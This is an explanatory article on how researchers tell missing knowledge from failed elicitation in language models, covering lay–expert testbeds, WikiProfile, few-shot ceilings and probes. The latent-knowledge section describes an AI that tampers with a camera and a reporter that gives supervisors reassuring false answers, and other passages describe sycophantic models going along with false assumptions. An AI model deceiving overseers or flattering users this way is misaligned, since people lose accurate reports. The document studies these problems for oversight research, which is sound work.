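# Telling missing knowledge from failed elicitation when a language model misses the expert answer

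## Two explanations for a wrong answer to an expert question

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it answers questions by making the same kind of prediction. When it gets a factual question wrong, there are two possible explanations, which a test score does not distinguish. One is missing knowledge, which means the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) contain neither the answer nor what the model would need to derive it. The other is elicitation failure, which means the parameters contain the answer but the method of asking does not bring it out.

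Researchers can study the difference between missing knowledge and failed elicitation with questions on which most experts give one answer, the expert answer, and most of the public gives another, the popular answer. A lay–expert testbed is a set of such questions that takes the expert answer as correct. A typical item is the learning-styles claim that people learn better when information reaches them in their preferred style, such as visual or auditory. Extensive research has found no such benefit. Yet Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, cite a survey in which 93% of teachers in the United Kingdom and 96% in the Netherlands accepted the claim. Suppose someone asks a language model whether the claim is true, and the model replies "correct".

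### Causes of a wrong answer

The model may not have stored the expert answer. The training text may have contained too few refutations of learning styles, or the model may have been too small to retain them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compares this case to an empty shelf, and compares a fact that the model has stored but cannot recall when asked to a lost key. For example, a model may be able to say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not which band played its first gig there. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, meaning that they could reproduce them in a favourable context, but without intermediate reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them when asked ordinary questions. These facts don't compete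 with a popular wrong answer, so the proportions may not carry over to a lay–expert testbed.

A model can also recall each relevant fact separately but fail to use the facts together. The experiments in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two candidate answers and used separate questions to check whether they knew the decisive fact about each candidate. A version of Claude passed both checks on 76% of the items but still chose wrongly on 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of its errors.

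The model may instead be reporting what people say. Training on human text rewards the continuation that a person would have written, and people often write false things, as the research group EleutherAI points out on its page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. *TruthfulQA* (2021), an early set of questions that invite common misconceptions, gives the same explanation for the poor scores of models at the time. One way to look for this is to ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, and then whether most people would. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) reports that models usually gave the same answer to both questions. A model should give matching answers when a statement is both true and popular, so the comparison is informative only where experts and the public disagree.

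Deference to the person asking has a similar effect. Richter and colleagues tested the free versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini available in early 2025 on 20 myths about the brain and learning. When asked directly whether each statement was correct, the models erred on 26–27% of the myths. The researchers then wrote requests that assumed the myth was true, such as a teacher's request for materials for "my visual learners", and counted an error whenever the reply failed to flag the misconception. The error rate rose to 51–66%. When they added an instruction to correct unsupported assumptions, it fell to 14–24%. The models' parameters were the same throughout, so missing knowledge cannot explain the differences. The lowest rates may make the models look somewhat better than they are, because every one of these requests contained a false assumption, and a model that objected to everything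 would have made no errors.

Finally, the model may guess. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a case designed so that the model could only guess. The researchers made pairs of poems and always counted the one that mentioned the sun as better, without telling the model this rule. They then applied a label-free method, meaning one that gets answers from a model without using any known correct answers. Their method, which searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model's own predictions, did no better than chance.

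A wrong answer reflects missing knowledge when the model doesn't have the expert answer, and guessing usually belongs in this category too. It reflects failed elicitation when the model has the answer but doesn't recall it, or has the relevant facts but doesn't use them. Repeating a popular belief, such as one about learning styles, can belong in either category, because a model can do this whether or not it also knows the expert answer.

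### The problem of latent knowledge

Interest in these questions comes largely from a worry that future systems will know more than the people who supervise them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault where an AI system guards a diamond. The system predicts what the security camera will show under each plan of action, and it carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to humans. Some plans would tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond after it is gone. The system must represent the tampering in some way to predict that video correctly, and the problem is to train it to report what it represents.

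One approach is to add a second output to the model, a "reporter", and train it to answer questions about simple cases in which humans are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training, because they give the same answers on the simple cases. The direct translator puts what the model has inferred about the room into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers differ when the tampering is too clever for a human to detect, and the simulator then gives the reassuring but wrong answer. If the human labels contain mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. This counterexample shows that training might produce a human simulator, but not how often it would.

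A lay–expert testbed recreates this situation on questions that people can already grade. The public stands in for the supervisors, the popular answer for the human simulator's output, and the expert answer for what the model knows but its supervisors do not. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that a stand-in is necessary because researchers have no correct answers to measure progress against where even experts struggle. The usual remedy is "sandwiching", in which a method can use help only from non-experts and experts grade the results.

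The imitation works only if the model holds the expert answer. Suppose a label-free method returns the popular answer on learning styles. If the model holds the expert answer, the method has failed in the way Christiano and colleagues feared. If the model doesn't hold it, no method without outside information could have done better, and the result is not evidence against this one.

There is some evidence that methods of this kind settle on the wrong feature. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on statements that varied in both factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked for correctness, most methods sorted the statements by politics. The paper lists human beliefs among the features that may be more prominent to a model than truth, though its experiments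 used other features, such as punctuation and the opinion of a character in the prompt.

### Base models, probes and ceilings

Much of this research uses base models, which have gone through the initial, long training on text but not the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. Post-training relies on human examples and ratings, so it may already have pushed an assistant towards answers that people like. Using base models avoids this influence but makes elicitation harder, because they continue text and do not reliably answer questions.

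Researchers have three main ways to elicit an answer. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples in the prompt before the question, without changing the model. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its parameters. Probing uses the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text, instead of its written answer. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on these activations to predict whether an answer is correct.

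Mallen and colleagues used probes to confirm that a model can represent the right answer internally while giving a wrong one. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. They then trained probes on correct labels and measured the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. The AUROC was 0.862 in Bob's prompts and 0.867 in Alice's, so the probes distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost equally well in both. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models to make these errors, the experiment doesn't show how common such cases are in ordinary models.

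All three tools can use golden labels, which are correct answers (here, the expert answers) given to a method as training data or examples. The score of a method that uses golden labels serves as a ceiling, an estimate of what the model knows. Canavan and colleagues use two ceilings, one from few-shot prompting with correct labels and one from a probe trained on correct labels. Researchers often report the gap recovered, which is the share of the distance from a baseline to the ceiling that a method closes. If a label-free method scores 60% and the ceiling is 85%, the natural interpretation is that the model could have answered many more questions correctly than it did with that method. This interpretation assumes that the golden labels brought out knowledge the model already had rather than supplying it.

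### Why success counts for more than failure

Calderon and colleagues build an asymmetry into their definitions. They put each question $q$ to a model eight times and let $g(q)$ be the share of correct replies among those that a grader can mark as right or wrong. A model encodes a fact $f$ if

$$\exists q \in \mathcal{E}_f: \; g(q) > 0.5,$$

where $\mathcal{E}_f$ is a set of prompts that recreate the passage in which the fact originally appeared, cut off before the answer. One success among these prompts is enough, because the model could hardly complete the passage reliably without having stored the fact. To count as knowing the fact, in their stricter sense, the model must pass on every question in a second set, which varies the phrasing and the direction of the question.

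Failure is weaker evidence than success about whether a model holds an answer, because a model that misses on one prompt might succeed on another, and nobody can try them all. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a model holds the answer. A model that holds it gives it on the test 60% of the time, and a model that doesn't gets it right by luck 5% of the time. A success then raises the probability that the model holds the answer to 92%, while a failure lowers it only to 30%. Failure becomes stronger evidence as the test gets better at bringing out answers that models hold. Many failures on varied prompts are also stronger evidence than one, although prompts that share a weakness will fail together.

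A correct answer is good evidence that the model had the knowledge only when the prompt does not give the answer away and luck is an unlikely explanation. The test in Koopman and Zuccon's *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) fails the first condition. They asked models to explain why each of 50 myths is a myth, then presented the statement again with that explanation attached. Belief in the myths fell to zero in three models and to 8% in GPT-4o, and Koopman and Zuccon conclude that the models had the knowledge to refute the myths. But their request had already told the models that each statement was a myth. When they instead asked for passages supporting the myths and attached those, belief rose to 65% in one model and 51% in another. The procedure therefore measures, in large part, how far a model goes along with the text in its prompt.

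The experiment also shows a difficulty specific to lay–expert testbeds. Training text contains both the lay and the expert answer, and a model can often argue fluently for either. The test therefore has to show that the model can identify "learning styles do not improve learning" as correct without help, not just that it can produce the sentence.

### A study of autism myths

An error rate alone does little to show why a model answered wrongly. For example, *When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) tested 178 people in Spain and three models, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, on 28 statements about autism. Eighteen statements were myths, such as "autistic people have no empathy", and ten were facts, two of them repeats. The paper reports an error rate of 36.2% for the people and 44.8% for the models together, with GPT-4 at 41.6%, Claude at 44.1% and Gemini at 48.7%.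 It attributes the result to the models' lack of the knowledge people gain by living alongside autistic people, since models have only text.

The figures fit other explanations equally well. A model that had learned a tenth of the expert answers and guessed the rest with a 50% chance of being right would err on 45% of the statements. So would a model that had learned every expert answer but gave the popular belief for 45% of the statements. According to the paper, the clinical literature refutes the empathy myth, so a model could have learned the refutation from text. The models appear to have been given each statement in only one wording, and the paper doesn't report their results for individual statements.

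The comparison with people is shaky too. A person counted as agreeing with a statement only at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, but the models' replies were recorded as percentages of agreement. A doubtful person who rates a myth 2 therefore makes no error, while a model that reports 30% agreement adds to the error rate. This would penalise cautious replies, and Claude tended to avoid blunt statements, according to the paper. The human total of 36.2% also doesn't match the paper's own tables, where the error rates for individual statements average about 24% and only three are above 36.2%. The paper does not explain how the true statements, where agreement is the right answer, entered the totals. A plain average of agreement over all 28 statements would give a flawless respondent 35.7%.

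Studies of related subjects suggest the opposite. Koopman and Zuccon found that four models accepted 8–24% of their psychological myths under a neutral prompt, compared with 51% and 63% in two sets of human results. But every statement on their list was false, so a tendency to answer "false" would have improved the models' scores. Richter and colleagues' figure for direct questions was 26–27%, compared with 40–60% in most surveys of teachers. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in all these studies. The autism study used the versions available in May 2025 but does not name them exactly, so it is hard to retest the same models with reworded statements and see which errors disappear.

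## Testing knowledge by prompting alone

A prompting test uses only a model's replies, so researchers can run it on commercial models whose parameters are private. Some of these tests use the correct answer only to grade the reply, while others include correct answers to similar questions in the prompt. A good score on the second kind is harder to interpret, because the examples may have supplied part of what the model appears to know.

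### The WikiProfile method

Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark to separate stored facts from recalled ones. It uses correct answers only for marking. Each fact links two things that appear in a Wikipedia passage. In one passage, three former members of Friends Again form the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. A direct question asks for the thing that appears later in the passage, here Paterson, and a reverse question asks for the earlier one, the band.

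A model passes a question if the grade $g(q)$ is above 0.5, meaning it is right more often than wrong over the eight attempts. A second language model marks the replies, and the grade leaves out any that are only partly right or that the marker cannot judge. Three correct replies, one incorrect and four excluded therefore give a grade of 0.75.

The first stage tests whether the model has encoded the fact. The model needs to pass only one of two versions. In the first, it continues the shortened Wikipedia passage, which is typically about 100 words. The second adds the direct question at the end, because assistants sometimes continue a passage plausibly without stating the fact. The model must answer without intermediate reasoning, so that a fact it works out from other facts does not count as encoded.

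The next stage removes the passage and tests whether the model knows the fact. The model must pass all four questions, two direct and two reverse. Each pair has one question worded much like Wikipedia and one worded conversationally. The researchers run this stage with and without thinking, meaning any intermediate text a model writes before its answer. Some models write it because their developers trained them to, and others because the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning.

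The two stages together place each fact in one of five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the 13 models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
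| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

In a sixth possible combination, a model knows a fact without thinking but fails both encoding tests. This happened in fewer than 0.5% of cases, which Calderon and colleagues treat as noise. The low rate also helps check the method, because this combination would be more common if the encoding tests often missed facts that a model had stored.

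To build the benchmark, the researchers sampled 10,000 Wikipedia pages and had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract facts and write the questions. They discarded a fact if a web search found more than one possible answer to any of its questions. This left 2,150 facts with ten questions each: the two encoding tests, the four knowledge questions and a multiple-choice version of each of those four. The 13 models produced more than four million replies. A grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the main grader on 98.2% of a sample. The researchers also checked by hand the facts on which four strong models all failed some question, and removed 43 faulty ones. Removing only hard cases could have raised those models' scores, but by at most about two percentage points.

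### Stored facts that models cannot recall

Adding the table's rows for recall with thinking and recall failure gives the share of facts that a model has stored but cannot recall directly. This share is 26% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5, slightly more than the paper's introduction reports. Even with thinking, these models failed to recall 11–12% of the facts. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while the share of facts stored but not directly recalled rose from about 14% to 40%. A wrong answer is thus more likely to reflect missing knowledge when it comes from a small model than from a large one.

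The strict definition of knowing accounts for part of these figures. For 40–50% of the unknown facts in the larger models, the model passed the direct questions and failed only the reversed ones. A user who asked only the direct question would not notice these failures. The 0.5 threshold matters less. With thresholds up to 0.99, the strongest models had still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures made up a larger share of the errors.

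Rare facts were much harder to recall than to store. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages they used. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of those, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare facts and 84.6% of the popular ones. Earlier research usually attributed poor performance on rare facts to limits on what models can store, but for the strongest models, difficulty with recall now seems the better explanation.

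Reverse questions gave a similar result. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the passage, and 74% when the question reversed it. The disadvantage disappeared in the multiple-choice versions, where nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions and the other four did about equally well in both directions. The models had evidently stored a link they could use in either direction, but they could not always produce the name without seeing it among the options.

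None of the 104 comparisons between the wording close to Wikipedia's and the conversational wording showed a statistically significant difference. Both wordings were neutral, however. When Richter and colleagues changed their questions about neuromyths into requests that presupposed the myth was true, error rates rose by tens of percentage points. A tester who wants to give a model a fair chance on a lay–expert item should therefore pay more attention to the question's assumptions than to its choice of synonyms.

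### Thinking as an aid to recall

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20 percentage points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and for GPT-5 it reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two. These gains are surprising because questions such as where Oasis played its first gig require no step-by-step reasoning.

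One of the three explanations Calderon and colleagues consider is that thinking might simply make the replies more varied, so that one of them is occasionally right. More variety would not make a model consistently right, yet with thinking, the models trained to think also answered more questions correctly nearly every time. The explanation does fit the Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and reasoned only because the prompt asked them to. With reasoning, they were right at least once on more questions but consistently right on fewer.

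Thinking might also let a model work out the answer from other facts. For example, the model could recall that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club that booked new bands, and then infer the venue. If this were the main cause, thinking should help with facts the model had not stored, but it recovered at most 20% of those. The comparison isn't decisive because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model that has not stored a fact may not have stored the related facts either. They favour the remaining explanation, that thinking helps the model retrieve a fact it has stored.

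In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) examined how reasoning might help a model recall facts. They used models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, so the parameters were the same in both conditions. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to match the original length. Accuracy on one set of 1,000 factual questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, and on another from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the sentence only once helped less. The model therefore seems to benefit from the extra computation itself, even when the text has no content. On the first set, however, results got worse once the filler text exceeded about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

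The content of the reasoning also helps. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, deleted any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context with reasoning switched off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, it named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal when it had to answer immediately, but gave the right name after reading its own list of the first nine.

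Recalling related facts can also lead the model to a wrong answer. On the first set of questions, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of the difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. On a lay–expert item, a model that starts by recalling the popular belief might likewise give the popular answer, though neither research team tested this.

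Reasoning models do not necessarily use thinking as well as they could by default. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on two sets of factual questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. The instruction improved their recall of facts, although such models do not need it for mathematics or programming. Further training improved recall again. A model that fails with thinking switched on may therefore still contain the answer.

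Gekhman and colleagues' main measure, pass@k, needs care on a lay–expert testbed. It is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, and they used up to 100 samples. Reasoning raised it for every model they tried, which they interpret as unlocking answers that the model could not otherwise reach. But if each answer is independently correct with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

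A model that guesses at random on a true-or-false question has $p = 0.5$, so it gives at least one correct answer in five attempts 97% of the time. Guessing can also succeed on some open questions, though less easily. One of the paper's examples asks for the year an inventor entered a hall of fame. Without reasoning, the model answered 2019, but the correct year was 2018. A hundred guesses at recent years would probably have included 2018.

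### From Wikipedia facts to expert questions

Some of these findings probably apply to lay–expert testbeds. Refutations of a popular belief are often rarer in ordinary text than the belief itself, so they may resemble the rare facts in WikiProfile, which strong models had usually stored but often could not recall. But a fact such as the name of a bassist has no popular wrong answer competing with it. On a question about learning styles, the model has to recall the refutation and also choose it over a claim that appeared many times in its training data, and WikiProfile does not measure that choice.

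The form of the question also differs. Most WikiProfile questions that test knowledge require the model to produce a name, whereas a lay–expert item often asks whether a statement is true. On reverse questions, the models could recognise answers that they could not produce, so simple recall failures may be less common on true-or-false items. If a model still gives the popular answer when shown both answers, the more likely causes are missing knowledge or a preference for the popular view.

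True-or-false items make lucky successes much more likely too. Suppose a model has no knowledge and guesses independently on each of the eight attempts. It will get at least five right, and so pass the question, 36% of the time. WikiProfile's encoding rule requires a pass on only one of two tests, so this model would satisfy it on 59% of the items. The rule works for names and dates because a guess is almost certain to be wrong. For a true-or-false item, it would be safer to require consistent success on both a statement and its negation, such as "matching lessons to learning styles improves results" and "matching lessons to learning styles does not improve results". A model that answers "true" to everything would also fail this test.

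The encoding test is hard to transfer. Calderon and colleagues chose passages from which a reader cannot guess the missing name. An encyclopaedia passage on learning styles would probably describe the failed experiments before the conclusion, so a model could infer the conclusion from the passage alone. Cutting the passage earlier would remove the clues, but also much of the context that helps the model recall what it has stored.

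The most important difference is that experts often derive an answer instead of remembering it. Suppose an item asks whether a country that is less productive than its neighbour in every industry can still gain from trading with it. Economists answer yes, and a model that never stored this conclusion could still reach it by working through a small numerical example. In WikiProfile's scheme, the item would count as inference without encoding. That profile covered at most 3.2% of the facts for any model, because the researchers selected facts that a model would have to remember. The profile could be much more common in economics or statistics.

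A model that fails an encoding test on such an item may still know everything it needs to derive the answer, so the failure does not show that knowledge is missing. The tester should let the model think, and should also check the premises with separate questions, such as what each country gives up when it makes one more unit of a product. If the model knows the premises but cannot reach the conclusion even with thinking, it is failing to combine them. More facts would not help, though better prompting or training might.

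### Golden examples as a ceiling

Instead of varying the question, researchers can show the model what a right answer looks like. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, whereas a golden few-shot prompt on a lay–expert testbed also contains other items with their expert answers. In the few-shot ceiling that Canavan and colleagues use, each prompt $x$ ends with a question such as whether a statement is true, and the researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible next words:

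$$s(x) = \log P(\text{yes} \mid x) - \log P(\text{no} \mid x).$$

A positive score counts as "yes". This method gets an answer even from a base model, but it doesn't let the model reason before answering, so it may underestimate what the model could achieve on items that require derivation.

Golden examples can also raise the score for reasons unrelated to the expert answers. They show the model the format of the task, including which words count as answers. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe how a trivial formatting detail affected accuracy. Earlier researchers had used prompts that ended with an extra space. In the training text of the Llama models used in this work, a number often follows such a space but a word seldom does, so the models mostly predicted numbers. Deleting the space did not change what the models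 knew, but it improved accuracy slightly with zero-shot prompts and by more with few-shot prompts.

Examples also indicate which concept the question is about, which the wording alone does not always make clear. Canavan and colleagues gave models comments from a news site and asked whether each one was sexually explicit. For almost every method that had no labels, or only labels from an easier task, the answers matched the comments' toxicity at least as well as their explicitness. Golden labels remove some of this ambiguity, because a comment that is toxic but not explicit is labeled "no". On a lay–expert testbed, the corresponding ambiguity is whether "correct" means what specialists have established or what people generally accept.

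Finally, the labels carry information about the answers. They show how often each answer occurs and may reveal a pattern that links statements to labels, and an example may be similar enough to a test question to give away its answer. This is a problem for a ceiling because a model can use such information without having known the expert answers beforehand.

### Random labels as a control

A simple way to separate these contributions is to keep the examples but assign their labels at random. The prompt still shows the format, the possible answers and the kind of statement involved, but its labels no longer indicate which statements are true. If random labels work as well as golden ones, the correct answers in the prompt contributed little.

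The control comes from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models, the largest being GPT-3, in two ways each, on up to 26 datasets for tasks such as judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions. Prompts normally contained 16 labeled examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by at most about five percentage points, and by an average of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. In some cases, even examples with only wrong labels kept more than 90% of the improvement that correctly labeled examples gave over a prompt without examples.

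Other changes lowered scores more. Taking the example texts from an unrelated source usually lowered them by 3–16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5–16 points for the models that predicted a label directly from the text. Listing the texts without labels, or the labels without texts, did little or no better than giving no examples. Min and colleagues conclude that examples mainly help a model locate a task it learned in its original training, and that they may not help at all with a task it has not already learned. Using few-shot prompting as a ceiling relies on that assumption.

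The most extreme exception was a model that lost nearly 14 points on a set of sentences from financial news. Min and colleagues also mention later work by Kim and others, in which reversing all the labels substantially lowered classification scores. Most of the datasets tested a skill that applies to every item, such as recognising a positive review, whereas a lay–expert testbed tests many separate pieces of knowledge, and the model may have some and not others.

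Shrivastava and colleagues applied the control to Llama 3.1 base models. Their three main datasets contained solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), pairs of replies that people had ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness (Alpaca), and answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Random labels recovered 53–93% of the gap in accuracy between giving the model no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. More than half of the apparent benefit of correct labels therefore came from showing the model examples at all.

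On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of few-shot prompting with golden labels. The gap was larger on GSM8K, where random labels reached about 61% with four examples and then stopped improving, while golden labels reached about 68% with 16. Accuracy without examples was about ten points below the random-label score, so random labels produced roughly ten of the 17 points gained with golden labels. The other seven required informative labels, though not necessarily human ones. Using the model's own earlier predictions as labels also improved the GSM8K score, after at least two rounds.

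A fourth dataset shows how the random-label control can mislead. The task was to judge from blog posts whether the writer was a man or a woman. The model was right about 75% of the time with no examples (zero-shot) and 78% with many golden examples, but random labels brought it significantly below the zero-shot score. Because the random labels lowered accuracy instead of only removing information, subtracting their score from the golden score would exaggerate what the golden labels contributed. Testers should therefore report the zero-shot score next to both.

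TruthfulQA is the closest of these datasets to a lay–expert testbed, and four examples with random labels improved accuracy on it by about 13 points. But Shrivastava and colleagues warn that their methods may fail where false human beliefs are consistent and prominent. Random labels mark the popular answer as correct about as often as the expert one, so the model can't infer from them which one the tester wants. A tester should therefore expect a large difference between golden and random labels on a lay–expert testbed, and that difference doesn't by itself show that the golden labels taught the model anything.

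### Knowledge or a choice of viewpoint

Suppose a base model scores 55% on a lay–expert testbed without examples, 60% with randomly labeled examples, and 80% with examples labeled with expert answers. The expert answers may have brought out knowledge that the model had failed to use, or they may have indicated whose view to report. A base model predicts text by many kinds of author, so after a page of statements marked as a psychologist would mark them, the most likely continuation is what a psychologist would write next.

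These interpretations are compatible. A model can report what psychologists think about learning styles only if it has stored their view or can work it out. So even if the examples merely pointed the model to the experts, the 80% is still good evidence about what the model has stored or can work out. But it is not evidence that the model treats the expert view as true and the popular view as a mistake, because the model may have stored both as things that different people say.

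The labels contain little information, which supports this. Sixteen true-or-false labels carry at most 16 bits. One bit is enough to indicate that the question is about the experts' answers rather than the public's, but 16 bits cannot convey the answers to 500 unrelated questions. If accuracy on those questions rises by 20 points, the extra correct answers must come either from the model's parameters or from a simple rule that fits the testbed. For example, a model could learn the rule "familiar claims are false" from a few examples without knowing any of the expert answers. The argument is also weaker when the test questions are related. An example stating that learning styles do not affect results would help a model with an item about "visual learners", even if the model had never encountered the research.

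Further prompts can help to separate these possibilities:

- **An instruction without labels.** The tester asks for the answer that most specialists in the field would give. If this alone raises the score from 60% to 78%, the golden labels had mostly served to identify the viewpoint.
- **Expert answers from another field.** Examples from medicine can point to the expert view in economics, but they reveal almost nothing about particular economic questions. If they work as well as examples from economics, the answers probably came from the model.
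- **Popular answers as labels.** If the model then gives popular answers to new questions, and gives expert answers after expert examples, the labels can select either view. The model must hold enough of both to produce them, unless it is following a rule about which claims sound familiar.

The instruction takes the least effort of the three prompts and uses no golden labels, so it is worth trying first. However, base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the tester may have to write it as part of a document, such as the heading of a survey of researchers. The other two prompts work only if the model uses the labels. Min and colleagues found that wrong labels often made little difference, so a model that keeps giving the same answers after popular examples may have ignored the labels, and its failure to switch would not show that it holds only one view.

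A low score with golden examples has more possible explanations than a high one. On GSM8K, the score was still improving as the number of examples rose to 16, so a ceiling based on four would have underestimated the model. The model may also have needed to think before answering, or it may hold the answer in a form that no prompt brings out. Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier research in which models encoded facts that were detectable only in their internal activations and that they did not produce even after extensive repeated sampling.

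## Supervised probes on the model's internal activations

A probe uses a model's activations instead of its replies, so it may find an expert answer that no prompt has brought out. Probing is also less demanding than prompting because the tester supplies the answers, and the model only has to process right and wrong ones differently. However, a supervised probe learns from gold labels, so the tester has to show that the probe's success comes from the model's knowledge and not from the probe's training.

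### How researchers build a probe

A typical recent recipe appears in *LUMOS* (2026). For each question, the researchers make one example with a correct answer and one with an incorrect answer, which they take from the model's own replies where possible. Wrong answers that the model itself produces are usually harder to recognise than wrong answers picked at random. The researchers feed each question and answer to the model and record the activations at the last token. Each layer gives a long list of numbers, $h$. They then fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the answer is correct:

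$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ is high for correct answers and low for incorrect ones. The model's parameters stay the same. The researchers train one probe per layer, keep the probe with the best AUROC on development questions, and score it on new questions.

The probe is a weighted sum because a calculation this simple can't work out, for example, whether learning styles affect results. If the probe separates right answers from wrong ones on new questions, the model must already represent something that correlates with correctness, though this need not be correctness itself.

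The final score should compare right answers with wrong ones, as AUROC does. *LUMOS* reports the average of $p$ over the correct answers only, so a probe that gave every answer a high score would do well.

On a lay–expert testbed, one example would pair a question with its expert answer, and the other would pair the same question with its popular answer. All items about one belief should go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the probe could, for example, learn from a training item that learning styles make no difference, and then recognise that answer in a reworded test item.

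A probe's training data need not come from the testbed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compared two kinds of probe on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, using the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better than probes trained on 70% of the MMLU questions, so training on the testbed's own questions does not always produce the best probe. A probe trained on simple facts also cannot learn a rule that reflects how the testbed's items were chosen, such as "familiar claims are false".

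### Contrast pairs and the choice of layer

A contrast pair is two copies of a prompt that differ only in the answer at the end, such as "True" and "False". Mallen and colleagues recorded the activations at the answer in both copies and fitted the logistic regression to the two sets joined together. The probe can then compare how the model processes the two answers to the same question. This method was the most accurate of their seven when trained in truthful contexts and tested in untruthful ones. They advise some caution because they had fine-tuned their models only on prompts that stopped before the answer.

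The choice of layer can decide a probe's result. Early layers have processed the text too little to contain much information about correctness. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports that, in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, AUROC was at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and about 0.95 from layer 16 onwards. Mallen and colleagues found that probes on late layers of their models sometimes tracked what the model was about to say instead of what was correct, so they used the earliest layer that achieves at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, this rule selects the first layer to reach 0.88.

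The earliest-layer rule can go wrong if the development questions are too uniform. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that classified simple factual statements almost perfectly from layer 4. On the same statements with "not" added, the probes from layers 4–10 gave almost exactly the wrong ranking, with an AUROC near zero. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement. If the development set had contained only the simple statements, the rule would have picked one of the faulty layers. The development questions for lay–expert testbeds should therefore include statements with and without a negation, because the expert answer is often a denial of the popular one.

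### Knowledge as the ranking of answers

AUROC usually pools the answers to many questions, so a probe can score well partly by telling easy questions from hard ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead define knowledge one question at a time. Let $A$ be the set of correct answers to a question $q$, including different wordings, and $W$ a set of plausible wrong answers. A scoring method $S$ gives each answer a number. The degree of knowledge is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

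$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{\tilde a \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right].$$

The full measure, $K$, averages $K_q$ over different wordings of the question. A second measure, $K^*$, is 1 if the ranking is perfect ($K = 1$) and 0 otherwise.

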